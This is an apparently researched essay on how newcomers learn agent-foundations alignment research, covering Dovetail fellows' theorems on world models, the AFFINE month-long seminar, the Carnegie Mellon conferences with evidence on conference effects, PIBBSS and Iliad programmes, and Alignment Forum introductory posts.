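A larger group started in late 2025. The fellows' closing talks, announced in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion*, ranged from the mathematics of reward to whether physics has a single correct description of reality. So the projects were still quite separate, though several concerned world models and Altair now shared the supervision with Harwood. Dovetail also planned a week in London in late March 2026 for five or six people, with time to work at a whiteboard. Dovetail's *Operations Contractor* gives the purpose as getting to know each other and exchanging more ideas.

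### What an agent's choices reveal

Santiago Cifuentes joined in November 2025 and worked on a theorem from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). The theorem concerns a world with finitely many states, where each action an agent takes leads to the next state with a fixed probability. The agent can follow instructions such as "do this, then that, or else do the other thing". Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that the agent's choices alone are enough to work out the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

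Their example is a robot that has to repair a machine or find an engineer. If it sets off to find the engineer, this shows which option is more likely to work. The proof uses more artificial choices of the same kind. For example, if pushing a stuck door opens it with probability 0.35, the agent might choose between betting that its next 20 pushes will open the door at most k times and betting that they will open it more than k times. Its first move shows which bet it takes. A perfect agent prefers "more than 6" to "at most 6", but prefers "at most 7" to "more than 7". The switch at 7 gives an estimate of the door's probability of opening, 7/20 or 0.35.

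In general, if p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the error satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

so an agent that can handle longer goals reveals a more accurate model.

Richens and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the agent never acts at random and can always see the state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. Randomness is a problem because an agent could toss a coin over every pair of bets. It would succeed at least half as often as an agent that always picked the better bet, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be less than 1/2. The agent must then favour the better bet whenever one is clearly better, and the point where its preference switches gives the estimate. The estimate is less accurate than before,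 but its error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The second extension, which Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive, is that the theorem still holds when every state looks the same to the agent. This works because the bets have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually get to the door and push it 20 times. Its only real decision is which bet to take at the start. Winning also depends on what actually happens, so the agent can win without knowing that it has won.

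Cifuentes also simplifies the bets for agents that don't randomise. With 20 pushes, each original pair of bets covers more than a million sequences of outcomes. His pairs need only two sequences, such as one success against several failures in a row. With the same door, one success has probability 0.35 and two failures in a row have probability 0.65² ≈ 0.42, so the agent bets on the failures. Three failures in a row have probability about 0.27, so it bets on the success instead. These two choices alone place p between about 0.32 and 0.38. The error now shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

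Cifuentes improves on the result of Richens and colleagues mainly by making each goal much simpler. He emphasises that his agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals, but that improvement is smaller than it looks, since Richens and colleagues point out that their own proof uses only n goals.

### Who chose the question

The leads chose the theorem. Dovetail's 2025 advertisement suggested adapting this paper by finding "a more plausible set of goals" that gives the same result. Cifuentes's simpler bets partly do this, though people wouldn't normally give a robot the goal of either one success or three failures in a row. The advertisement doesn't mention randomness or hidden states, so those questions could have come from Cifuentes or from his conversations with the leads.

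They are natural questions for anyone who reads the original paper. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, by Goyal and Yadav, also extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything, by assuming that the world can be reset and probed again. It is a good sign that two people outside Dovetail chose to work on the problem, but removing an assumption that the original paper had already labelled as a simplification doesn't take unusual taste.

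Cifuentes shows more independent judgement in his comments on his own theorem. He points out that if goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could perform perfectly without knowing anything about its world. He also suspects that the result could fail if the agent had to hurry. As a new problem, he proposes working out what an agent's choices reveal when its goals are about its observations. Readers can learn from these comments, as from Demski's complaints about his own tiling theorems, which result would be worth having next.

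Cifuentes dated the paper 4 February 2026, about three months after he joined. Dovetail had warned in its 2025 advertisement that results seem to take longer than ten weeks, and the 2026 version refers to "big results". Cifuentes started from a finished theorem and could reuse much of its proof. Most of Dovetail's problems don't offer that advantage, and Dovetail's *Our research agenda* says they have no well-defined success criteria because the field is pre-paradigmatic.

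### Another fellow stays on

Winter Cross, from the same group of fellows, worked on the agent structure problem itself. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* compares agents in a world that keeps growing. The simplest design is a finite table that lists actions for particular situations, with one default action for all others. As the world grows, almost every situation falls outside the table, so in the long run the agent does no better than one that always takes the default action. Cross proves that if a simple machine with finitely many internal states improves faster than every such agent, its diagram must contain at least two loops that lead to different actions. The machine therefore can't be equivalent to a table, and must be using some pattern that its inputs share.

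Cross says this is far from what anyone would call an agent. The post combines Altair's version of the problem with the framework from Richens and colleagues, so this question also started with work the leads had recommended.

Cross has continued to do research with Dovetail. One later project was a model of the fragility of value, the idea that an AI system with slightly wrong values could produce a very bad outcome. That topic was also on Dovetail's 2025 list, but without a finished theorem to start from. *The Probability of an Event under a Simplicity Prior* describes a difficulty that came up during the project. A simplicity prior gives simpler possibilities a higher probability, but the probability it gives to a fixed event can be made as large or as small as one likes. Cross published this as a separate short post, so the next person to try the problem can learn about the difficulty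 without having to ask.

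## The AFFINE seminar: learning from peers for a month

The Agent Foundations Field Network, or AFFINE, began as an attempt to house several of the researchers MIRI parted with in 2024. They no longer had an employer, though Abram Demski writes in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that people inside and outside MIRI had encouraged him to continue roughly the same research. AFFINE applied on the researchers' behalf to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to the investor Jaan Tallinn, but got relatively little. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) covers $19 million of grants and doesn't name AFFINE, though the list is incomplete.

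The next year went better. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists two entries for AFFINE totalling $244,000, less than 1% of the round. The Fund recommended similar or larger amounts for some researchers with their own entries: $202,000 for James Payor's research, $258,000 for John Wentworth's and $593,000 for a programme led by Sam Eisenstat, formerly of MIRI's team. Researchers therefore had little financial reason to apply through a network.

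By early 2026 AFFINE was raising money for a month-long seminar for newcomers. Its creator, Mateusz Bagiński, had studied cognitive science and worked as a programmer. In 2024 he was a PIBBSS fellow under Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had researched alignment at MIRI for about seven years. So some of MIRI's way of thinking probably reached the seminar through this apprenticeship, although the organisers wanted to rely on apprenticeships as little as possible.

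### A month in a chateau

The seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026 at Hostačov, a chateau in the countryside near Prague. The thirty participants paid nothing and got rooms and meals. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) gives a budget of $179,520, which a private funder covered. That is about $6,000 per participant, including staff costs, which is not much more than the $5,000 a month MATS gives each participant for living expenses.

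The organisers wanted newcomers to understand large pieces of the alignment problem and didn't expect new research. In AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, they asked for fast learners who cared about the truth, and said these traits mattered far more than prior knowledge. Each participant would pick a topic from a list, read about it, discuss it and then teach it to someone else.

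The plan was for about eight hours of this each weekday, or roughly 180 hours over the month. In practice, talks and workshops took place on four days a week, and participants ran their own sessions on two more. How much time they spent with experienced researchers depended partly on whom they sought out.

Nineteen people served as mentors, some for the whole month and others briefly or by video. They included Demski, Richard Ngo and Vanessa Kosoy, who have each led a stream at MATS. After a rush of applications, AFFINE added an online version for people with five to ten hours a week available. Online participants could watch the main talks and join discussions but had no mentored projects.

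### Why the learners did the teaching

There are too few good mentors for everyone who wants one, but the organisers are more concerned that mentoring discourages the "heroic agency" they hope to see in future researchers. They argue that people explore more freely when no single mentor is watching.

AFFINE built an app that collected reading material and let participants list the topics they were able and willing to explain. Anyone who wanted to learn a topic could find someone who had listed it and arrange a session. The organisers believe that explaining an idea forces people to rebuild it in their own terms, so the teacher learns too. They say participants got most of their expertise from each other.

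Under the first plan, people would have chosen stable groups of three to five in the second week. Linda Linsefors, who has run AI Safety Camp, thought this was a mistake. An organiser who goes by plex also preferred looser groups, because people who keep changing partners can keep passing on what they have just learned. Benson-Tilsen recommended studying in pairs, as students do in a yeshiva, and setting aside a couple of hours for people to walk and think alone.

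### Participants who kept producing

Benson-Tilsen also worried that asking participants to present what they had learned would pressure them to "publish or perish". He suggested giving full credit to someone who presented a very basic question, described how they had kept thinking about it, and explained why the obvious answers didn't satisfy them. plex replied that most people would present existing ideas, so they wouldn't need results of their own.

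Benson-Tilsen was right to worry. The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on their output or on how many concepts they learned, but participants didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted so they could produce it. AFFINE had also advertised a possible year-long fellowship for about ten of them, which probably made this worse.

About halfway through the seminar, the organisers called a mandatory meeting and told participants to stop, saying they were focusing far too much on legible output and too little on alignment. The organisers now said outright that participants were there to work on ambitious theory, not on anything empirical or anything they could make much headway on in a month. All they had to do was "look in the right type of direction". One participant was very impressed by this and had never heard of organisers doing it at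 another event.

The organisers believe that participants eventually thought more freely, but say they can't measure it. They point to the number of whiteboards that people filled and refilled instead of writing or reading papers. This is weak evidence of independent thinking, because participants who had been trying to please the organisers now knew they could do it by filling whiteboards.

### How deadlines pick the problem

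The organisers blame the field's incentives for this habit. Researchers still lack good concepts for minds, goals and values, so they can't yet state the central problem of alignment satisfactorily. Finding better concepts may take years, with little to show along the way. But funders favour work they can assess, and most training programmes expect results within months. The only predictable way to get a result that fast is to accept an existing framing of the problem and answer a question within it.

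A newcomer might therefore study how to control weak or moderately capable AI systems, where other sciences already supply the methods, and never get to what would make a superintelligent system safe. The organisers say researchers reliably solve problems they can already formalise but are troublingly slow to acquire new formalisms.

Several people who commented on the seminar proposal had seen something similar. Sandy Tanwisuth, who worked with Ngo at MATS in 2025 and has been involved with several AI safety organisations, thought pressure to produce measurable results had reduced Tanwisuth's output. Lucius Bushnaq, later a mentor at the seminar, often got the impression that MATS graduates hadn't heard even the basic case for why alignment might be hard. These are the impressions of people who wanted the seminar funded, but MATS did once grade research plans partly on their planned outputs.

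Incentives are probably only part of the explanation. Johannes Mayer, another future mentor, had tried to teach alignment research and struggled mainly to get people to seriously attempt the hard problems. They got distracted by something tractable and unimportant, or studied mathematics instead. He wrote that learning linear algebra may be difficult, but at least the path is clear. If Mayer is right, people will drift towards easier work even when nobody sets a deadline, as they did in the first half of the seminar.

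Legible output also helps learners, because strangers can tell them when it is wrong. The theorem Santiago Cifuentes proved at Dovetail probably answers a side question by AFFINE's standards, but anyone who knows the mathematics can check it, and he finished with a good idea of which problem to try next. When someone spends a month on a question too vague to answer, usually only an experienced researcher can tell whether they are doing valuable work or are confused.

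### High scores and seven friends

On a scale of one to ten, participants gave an average of 9.1 for how strongly they would recommend the seminar and 8.6 for its impact on their model of the alignment problem. They rated its long-term effect on their productivity at 8 and on their mental state at 8.1. A month later, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar and would consider asking more than ten for a small favour, such as reviewing a post.

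AFFINE calls these figures really good, but introduces them with "The numbers don't matter" and a warning that anyone who stares at them for long enough will "reward-hack" themselves, meaning they will chase the score and forget what it was supposed to measure.

The warning is fair, because a score of 8.6 means participants thought their picture of the problem had changed a lot, and a persuasive mistake could have changed it just as much. The scores for long-term effects are predictions, since only a month had passed. The figures also include no comparison with similar people who spent May reading at home.

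The number of contacts is more informative because theorists depend on colleagues for criticism. A newcomer who can send a draft to seven people is better off than one who can send it to nobody.

Participants' comments suggest that the seminar's length mattered too. One, Xylix, said chances to explore ideas like this usually last a day or a weekend, which forces people to sprint. Haru Kim valued being able to think about fundamental questions without anyone asking for immediate output.

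Some participants didn't want to be researchers, and instead worked or hoped to work in governance or public communication. The organisers first saw this as a problem for a theory seminar, but changed their minds when these participants said it had been much more useful to them than events about governance. The organisers think that people who understand how unsettled the field is will be harder to mislead with a minor technical breakthrough, and they now want to deliberately invite some people who don't plan to do research.

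### Whether beginners can correct each other

Seven beginners can agree with each other and all be wrong, and how much this matters depends on what they are teaching. The seminar touched on the quantiliser, a proposed design for an AI system that limits how hard it pursues its goal. Instead of taking the action it rates highest, the system starts from the actions a person might ordinarily take, keeps the 10% it rates best, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how often people take them. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it would be for a person. If a person would do something disastrous one time in 10,000, the system will do it at most one time in 1,000, however highly it rates the disaster.

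A participant who learned this last week can explain it at a whiteboard, and the listener can check the arithmetic. Both will find it much harder to judge whether ordinary human behaviour is a safe enough starting point, or whether such a limited system would be worth building. If the teacher has a bad opinion on either question, the listener may adopt it along with the arithmetic and pass both on. The app does little to prevent this, since participants decided for themselves what they could explain.

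AFFINE's selection criteria could make this worse. It asked for "decent team players" who would want to save the world if they thought human extinction was likely. Ngo objected that the first criterion was a bad way to find amazing scientists and that the second would mainly attract people with motives that make them worse at open-ended theory. plex said the aim was to exclude people who are reckless or too incurious to have a good conversation, while keeping those who disagree because they care about the truth. But people who get on well and share a sense of mission may still be slow to tell each other that an idea is hopeless.

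The design does offer some protection against mistakes. Mentors were around to catch them, and a participant who heard the same idea from three people could notice where their explanations differed. Teaching also exposes gaps that a reader can skip over. An ordinary apprentice can pick up a mentor's mistakes too, and has fewer chances of a second opinion than the seminar's participants, who could ask several mentors who disagreed with one another. Ngo, for example, thinks it is often counterproductive to persuade people that alignment is hard, and would much rather they learned why it is interesting.

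On the largest question of taste, the organisers told everyone which kind of work to do and which to avoid. Participants may have chosen their own topics within those limits, but the judgement that foundations matter most came from the organisers, not from peers.

Mayer doubted that the seminar would teach research skill at all. He thought the proposal had no model of the skill's components, such as noticing your own confusion and carrying on when there is no obvious next step. Bagiński answered that the seminar was mainly for learning what is already known, including which lines of thought predictably fail and why. He and his colleagues would work hard to teach research skills, mostly during the eleven-month fellowship that was supposed to follow, but he still didn't expect most people to acquire them.

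That fellowship was still a plan when the seminar ended. The organisers had estimated that a seminar alone would achieve 44% of the value of their full $1.6 million proposal, and that another $60,000 for a minimal fellowship would raise this to 70%. plex later thought this was too optimistic about what they could do on a tight budget. Benson-Tilsen had urged funders to pay for at least the minimal version. He thinks that learning to approach the problem probably takes several years, and that some of what people learn in one month might go to waste without longer support.

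### When AI can answer the question

The organisers have another reason to train people to find questions. AI models have become very good at precisely stated problems whose answers can be reliably checked, such as those in coding and technical mathematics. Developers can easily reward a model for solving these, so AFFINE expects models to keep improving faster at them than at problems nobody has framed yet. Demski reports that with Claude 4.8 he passed "some sort of tipping point", after which he felt he could just keep making progress. The organisers found a newer model, Fable, much better still at mathematical research.

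The organisers think people will by default hand the alignment of superintelligent systems to weaker AI systems. Even if the weaker systems are trustworthy, somebody has to evaluate their work, which is very difficult for anyone who couldn't have done it themselves. Machine-checked proofs only partly solve this, since somebody still has to judge which theorems are worth having. The organisers therefore expect progress to depend on people who "actually get the problem".

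The weak point is the assumption that models will stay bad at finding questions. Tests of AI systems' research judgement can check this forecast. Experienced researchers could rate a model's questions much as a mentor rates a learner's, and developers could train the model on those ratings. The ratings would be slower and less reliable than a proof checker's feedback, but human learners have to rely on the same kind of ratings.

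Even if the forecast is right and the skill will be scarce and valuable, a month among other beginners may not be a good way to learn it. MATS reached a similar view of demand after interviewing employers, but still relies on mentors.

### A second seminar in January

The organisers say they "messed up a bunch" the first time. Next time, they want to explain the purpose from the first day and begin with the hard problems and the obvious ways existing models fall short. After that they plan to schedule less, because they consider standing around a whiteboard and thinking the most valuable thing participants did. They also want the app to match people by how they understand a topic, not just by the articles they have read.

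AFFINE has scheduled the second seminar for January and still wants to start a longer fellowship. In the long run it hopes to build a hub and support several research organisations. It is also talking to PIBBSS about working together. AFFINE received $10,000 to prepare the next event, and the three members of the core team planned to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months.

They intended to spend some of that time studying MIRI's workshops and Wentworth's training at MATS, and testing exercises on volunteers they call "lab rats". Mayer had said Wentworth was the only person he knew who had thought seriously about how to teach these skills and then tried it on a fairly large scale, though he thought Wentworth had covered only a fraction of them. The organisers also want workshops in which one person proposes a plan and another tries to break it, much like Wentworth's game tree. They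 would also like each participant to have a particular mentor for open-ended guidance, which would restore part of the arrangement they had tried to do without.

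## The Agent Foundations conferences at Carnegie Mellon

Many of the contacts AFFINE's participants made were presumably other beginners. A newcomer who wants to meet people already working on agent foundations can apply to a small conference at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It lasts five days, which is far too short to learn a research skill but may be enough to find out whose judgement is worth learning from.

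### Five days in Pittsburgh

The third meeting in the series took place on 2–6 March 2026. Iliad, a nonprofit for alignment theory, ran it, and Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) announced that it would host about 35 people. The second meeting was in March 2025. The first was probably in 2023, since a reader of *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* remembered a 2023 conference as "great". It is unclear who started the series.

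The 2025 organisers planned for 30 to 40 people, with talks, breakout sessions and other activities. They invited papers, which authors could also submit elsewhere, and anyone could offer a talk. The event was free and included lunch and dinner. Attendees had to pay for their own travel and accommodation, which favours people who live nearby or have a salary or grant.

The organisers suggested 17 topics in 2025, many of them familiar mainly to readers of the Alignment Forum. These included acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate cooperate by reasoning about each other, and ontological crises, in which an agent discovers that the world doesn't contain the things its goals refer to. The 2026 list had six topics: decision theory, learning theory, causality, abstractions and world models, logical induction, and bounded optimality (the best a program can do with limited computing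 power). A philosopher or computer scientist with no connection to AI safety would recognise most of these.

Beginners could apply, but the organisers didn't explain how they would choose among applicants. Under Iliad's announcement, a local student interested in AI safety asked whether to come despite having nothing to contribute, or whether the organisers wanted a more professional atmosphere. The student was encouraged to apply through the same form as everyone else, but warned that space was limited.

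Before the 2025 meeting, a reader who might not be able to attend asked whether anyone would record the sessions, but nobody answered under the announcement. There seems to be no public account of either meeting, so people who weren't there can't easily find out what attendees argued about or who began working together.

### What a newcomer could pick up

In a group of 35, each person could talk to every other person for half an hour in a total of 17 hours. Abram Demski's MATS participants get about twice that much meeting time over twelve weeks, but mostly with one expert. A newcomer at the conference gets less time with each expert but can compare many more of them.

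Some of what researchers could learn at the conferences is simply news of each other's work. If Santiago Cifuentes had met the two researchers outside Dovetail who were extending the same theorem about world models, the three could have divided the work or compared their assumptions.

Attendees can also ask about ideas that experts have dropped. If Demski came, he could probably explain over lunch why he and his co-authors rejected the earlier version of their last tiling theorem, which might save a newcomer weeks of trying to revive it.

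The discussion after a talk is the best chance to see researchers use their taste. Suppose a speaker presents a theorem about an agent that trusts its later self. One listener objects that no real agent could satisfy the second assumption, another asks whether the theorem still holds for agents that learn, and a third asks why anyone needs it. A newcomer who guesses the objections beforehand learns what experienced people notice first and whether they agree. The newcomer also learns who is good at spotting a false step and who is better at seeing what a result is for.

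Attendees will rarely find out that week which objection to their work was right. They can return with a better version, but perhaps not until the next conference. They also get practice in choosing problems only if they bring one of their own and somebody has time to discuss it.

### The conference a hurricane cancelled

Researchers have measured some effects of academic conferences, mostly by counting who writes papers together afterwards. But people who go to conferences may be keener to collaborate anyway. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018) avoided this problem by studying the American Political Science Association's 2012 annual meeting, which Hurricane Isaac forced it to cancel with less than 48 hours' notice. The association had already published the programme, so they knew who would have been there.

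They compared these people with participants in the previous three years' meetings. To allow for other changes over time, they also used data from a similar political science conference in the Midwest, which went ahead in 2012. Their data covered 17,467 academics. Normally about 16% of participants later wrote a paper with someone else on the programme, not counting co-authors of the paper they presented there. The cancellation reduced this share by 2.4 percentage points, or roughly a sixth.

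The drop in collaboration was among people from different institutions. It was largest among those presenting on the same broad theme, whose chance of working together roughly halved. The estimated drop was smaller and less certain for people who had definitely planned to attend. Campos and colleagues found no clear change in how many papers people published overall, and some may have found other co-authors. So the conference seems to have affected whom people worked with more than how much they produced.

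In a group of 35, a difference of 2.4 percentage points is less than one person. But a political science meeting with about 4,000 participants, most of whom never met, is a poor guide to the Pittsburgh conference.

The Gordon Research Conferences are much more similar. They bring 80 to 150 scientists to a remote site for a week, with one session at a time and informal activities in the afternoons. Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, studied 1,254 people who attended 15 of these conferences in biology between 1992 and 1995. They matched each attendee with one or two scientists who hadn't attended but had similar research interests, experience and publication records. Attending increased collaboration with other attendees by 9.4% among people who had never published with anyone there, and by 19.5% among people who had.

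Junior researchers gained more than senior ones, and people who lived near the venue gained more than those who travelled far. Both results are encouraging for the student in Pittsburgh. This comparison is weaker than the hurricane comparison because matching can't fully account for how much someone wants to find collaborators. Chai and Freeman tried to correct for this by using predictors of attendance, such as distance from the venue.

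What people do in a session also seems to matter. In *Colocation and Scientific Collaboration*, Boudreau, Ganguli and colleagues (2012) ran a field experiment in Harvard Medical School's hospitals and research centres. They randomly divided researchers among small brainstorming sessions at an information event about a grant. Campos and colleagues report that participants were 75% more likely to apply for the grant with someone from their own room than with someone from another. But at the political science meetings, being in the same session made no clear difference.

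One likely reason is that people in a brainstorm discuss what they might do next, while most people at a panel listen to finished papers. A grant application is also quicker to write than a paper, and everyone at the Harvard event had the same grant in mind. Still, the comparison suggests that breakout sessions would start more collaborations in Pittsburgh than talks would.

### Whether judgement improves

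These figures all measure collaboration, which doesn't show whether people chose good problems. Campos and colleagues' closest measure of judgement is journal quality. People from the cancelled meeting who published together did so in journals ranked, on average, five places lower than those used by co-authors whose conference took place. Campos and colleagues think conferences help academics find more suitable co-authors. Better choice of problems could also explain part of the difference, but their data can't separate it from better partners.

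Chai and Freeman suggest that questioning a presenter can pass on tacit knowledge better than reading the article. This is plausible, and it is the main reason to expect a conference to improve research taste, but they counted co-authored papers and didn't test the idea.

There is better evidence that people learn about ideas at conferences. iSchools' *Knowledge Diffusion at Academic Conferences* describes research that used timetable clashes to test this. Attendees later cited papers about 50% more often when they were free to hear the talk than when it clashed with another. Many of these papers covered ideas they hadn't planned to learn about.

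*The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* concerns scientists who met while reviewing grant proposals for the US National Institutes of Health. Grant reviewers have to say which problems are worth pursuing and defend their answers, so a newcomer would learn a lot about taste by listening to them. After serving together, pairs of reviewers cited each other more for up to ten years, and the effect was larger the more often they had met. This shows that they used each other's work, but they could have done so without becoming better judges of it.

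In a field as small as agent foundations, many people at a 35-person meeting will already know each other. Chai and Freeman's figures suggest that such people benefit from meeting again. But the political science results suggest that conferences are especially useful for connecting people with others outside their usual circle, which requires the organisers to attract outsiders.

### Pockets of deep expertise

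In the 2023 dialogue *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Matt MacDermott discussed how to attract outsiders to the field. They took its value for granted and asked how to strengthen it. MacDermott wondered whether it should keep its "idiosyncratic current form" or become more like an ordinary academic field. He thought progress might be possible mainly because few people had tried. He wanted many more people with different kinds of expertise to think about agency, hoping that a small fraction would discover something important.

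Ammann also wanted a wider range of methods, for a slightly different reason. Every theory leaves out some detail, and nobody yet knows which details of intelligent behaviour are safe to ignore. If researchers who ignore different details reach similar conclusions, those conclusions are more trustworthy. She still wanted the field to keep its questions fairly narrow.

Gietelink Oldenziel, who later helped organise the 2026 conference, was less impressed by academia as a whole. He guessed that at least 90% of academic work in science and engineering is predictably irrelevant or otherwise bad. He thinks much of the progress comes from "pockets of deep expertise", small groups that build very specific knowledge over a long time. Such a group may have solved three parts of a problem and be stuck on the fourth, so outsiders see neither an answer nor a useful product. He proposed betting on many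 different groups, as a venture capitalist would.

This may fairly describe the people working on tiling. But a group that has spent ten years on the wrong problem also has nothing to show outsiders, and Gietelink Oldenziel acknowledges that many people who claim deep expertise are frauds or mistaken. Someone has to know a group's work well to tell the difference. Hearing the group defend its assumptions for a week against people from other fields should help, provided those people understand enough to object.

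### Reverse MATS

MacDermott proposed a reversed version of MATS to get outsiders involved. Alignment has many well-read junior people who lack mentors, while other fields have experienced researchers who know nothing about alignment. He suggested that a junior alignment person could work as a research assistant to an expert in a field such as information theory, and the two could look for a connection together. They first called this "Anti-MATS", but renamed it "Reverse MATS" after people thought one of them was against MATS.

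The expert would teach the junior person how to carry a research project through, and learn from them the standard ways alignment ideas fail. For example, an expert new to alignment may assume that an AI system rewarded for some result will end up wanting that result, which doesn't follow. Without the junior person to catch this mistake, the expert could build a whole research programme on it.

The arrangement would probably teach the junior person a lot about research in general. It is less promising for teaching taste in agent foundations, because the junior person would have to judge whether a connection to alignment was worth pursuing.

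Ammann liked the idea but doubted that juniors should be the main part of it. She thought organisers would need workshops, conferences and personal contacts to find senior people, since open applications wouldn't be enough. Gietelink Oldenziel said that ideas, not money, persuade academics, who have to believe that a problem is interesting and tractable and that their own methods will work on it. He also wanted people who cared about alignment, believed it needed theory, and accepted that large neural networks work.

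Ammann had seen people become absorbed in puzzles about agency without connecting them to AI risk, so she wanted alignment to guide the choice of questions. A reader disagreed, arguing that the field needed more people who were simply puzzled by agency, because nobody knows the right basic concepts yet and giving everyone the same list of problems could make them all think alike. The reader pointed out that Charles Darwin, Michael Faraday and Claude Shannon did a lot of open-ended exploration before arriving at their theories.

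Another reader compared agent foundations to climate science. A climate scientist may choose a question because the answer could help reduce climate change, and should check from time to time that this is still true. Day to day, though, they try to understand the climate, and journals don't reject their papers for having no obvious use. This seems the more workable position. It also separates the taste a learner needs to choose a question for a good reason from the curiosity they need to follow it without constantly justifying it.

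### How PIBBSS recruits from other disciplines

Ammann had been testing her own answer since 2021, when she co-founded PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems). Its summer fellowship matches researchers from many disciplines with alignment mentors. Applicants submit a research proposal as part of a work trial, and the mentors make the final decisions, according to comments by people at PIBBSS on *Why I funded PIBBSS*. PIBBSS therefore sees how applicants choose problems before it admits them, which is unusual for a training programme.

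Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, wrote that post in 2024 after giving PIBBSS $25,000. He praised its record with experienced academics from outside computer science and named three successes. Of these, only Martín Soto's work on decision theory is clearly agent foundations. Gabriel Weil worked on using tort law to make AI companies liable for harm, and Adam Shai worked on computational mechanics.

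Shai and his colleagues, for example, took a method from outside the field, computational mechanics, and used it to study what AI models keep track of. The method came from physics, and researchers use it to work out what an observer has to remember about a system's past to predict its future as well as possible. For instance, a source might print 0s and 1s at random but never print two 1s in a row. After a 1 the next symbol must be 0, and after a 0 it could be either. An observer only needs to remember the last symbol, however long the history, so every possible past belongs to one of two groups. By 2024 Shai was a confirmed speaker at Iliad's first large conference, alongside John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy, Scott Garrabrant and James Crutchfield, a physicist who helped to create computational mechanics.

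Kidd thinks MATS is poorly suited to people who connect theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. They need perhaps 12 to 24 months, and MATS is shorter. It also chooses people to fit its mentors' preferences and focuses more on scientific and engineering skills than on coming up with ideas. He worried that PIBBSS was moving towards mainstream interpretability and urged it to "embrace the weird".

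Ammann, who had stepped down as leader that June, replied that she hadn't been entirely happy with the research from the first two years. She had seen many intriguing theories come to nothing because nobody could test them against a real system. She wanted roughly 10–15% of fellows to work on machine learning experiments, but would worry about the programme losing its character if that share rose above 20%. A mentor who works on interpretability agreed that the mixture helped, since theorists heard what people were observing and experimenters picked up new ideas.

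Adam Scholl, a commenter, doubted that quick feedback from existing systems was so important. He found it hard to imagine Darwin, Shannon or Sadi Carnot, a founder of thermodynamics, describing their work that way, and asked whether PIBBSS would admit them. Lucas Teixeira, its research director, said it would, and that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon hadn't benefited from the industrial advances of their day. Carnot's case partly supports both men, because he was thinking about steam engines that already existed, but his theory described an ideal engine that nobody could build.

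PIBBSS and Iliad later tried a shorter programme together, the *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*. It offered mathematicians and physicists six weeks with mentors and a stipend of $6,000 to $15,000. The residency focused on developing a research proposal, so newcomers could practise choosing a problem with experienced people nearby to criticise their choice.

Iliad has since replaced the residency with two programmes, described in *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*. The Intensive is a course of about a month that covers agent foundations among many other subjects. The Fellowship lasts three months and gives participants a mentor and time to produce substantial results. Iliad selects people for both by its estimate of their mathematical strength, according to *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs*. Mathematical strength is easier to judge than taste, and is probably a reasonable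 basis for choosing people for a course.

Iliad scheduled the August 2026 Intensive at the same Berkeley venue as its much larger annual conference, starting three days after the conference ended. *Announcing: ILIADIII* invited 150 to 200 people to the conference, where participants could propose and lead their own sessions. Anyone admitted to both could hear at the conference which questions experts cared about, then stay for three weeks to learn the background.

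## What the forum posts record and what they leave out

Someone who can't get to Pittsburgh or Berkeley can still read most of the field's work for free. Much of it is on the Alignment Forum, which launched on 29 October 2018 and replaced the older Agent Foundations Forum, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. Posts outnumber papers in alignment research generally. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) drew on 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 full-length papers from the preprint server arXiv.

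### Where newcomers start

Three introductions stand out on LessWrong's page for the tag *Agent foundations*. One is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue set in a world that has rockets but no theory of orbits. Some researchers are trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever, and they have to explain why they aren't designing a rocket to the Moon. A reader learns that a problem with no obvious use can be the simplest case of something nobody understands.

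John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) starts from the fact that people who optimise hard for a stand-in for what they want usually end up with something else. He looks for concepts exact enough to hold up under that optimisation. In an example much like one of his, an engineer wants no information to pass between two parts of a machine, and checks that their signals have zero correlation. Suppose the first signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second is its square. The correlation is zero, but the second signal shows whether the first was 0. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about the other, would detect the leak.

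*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, surveys the problems an agent faces because it is part of the world it reasons about, including Vingean reflection.

All three explain why somebody would work on foundations at all. This is a judgement of taste, and text seems to convey it well. They are less helpful for then choosing which open problem is worth a year of work.

### What votes reward

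At the end of February 2026, Wentworth's introduction had 317 points, the most of any post under the tag. Demski's post about losing his job at MIRI came second with 265. None of the seven highest-scoring posts presents a new theorem. James Payor's small tiling result had 72 points, and Ali Cataltepe's work on string machines had 21 points and two comments.

People probably vote for posts they can follow, so these scores don't mean that voters think little of theorems. But a newcomer who starts with the highest-scoring posts will see many arguments for the field before seeing anyone practise it. The tags don't help much either, since users assign them and the agent foundations page includes a post about customer-service bots.

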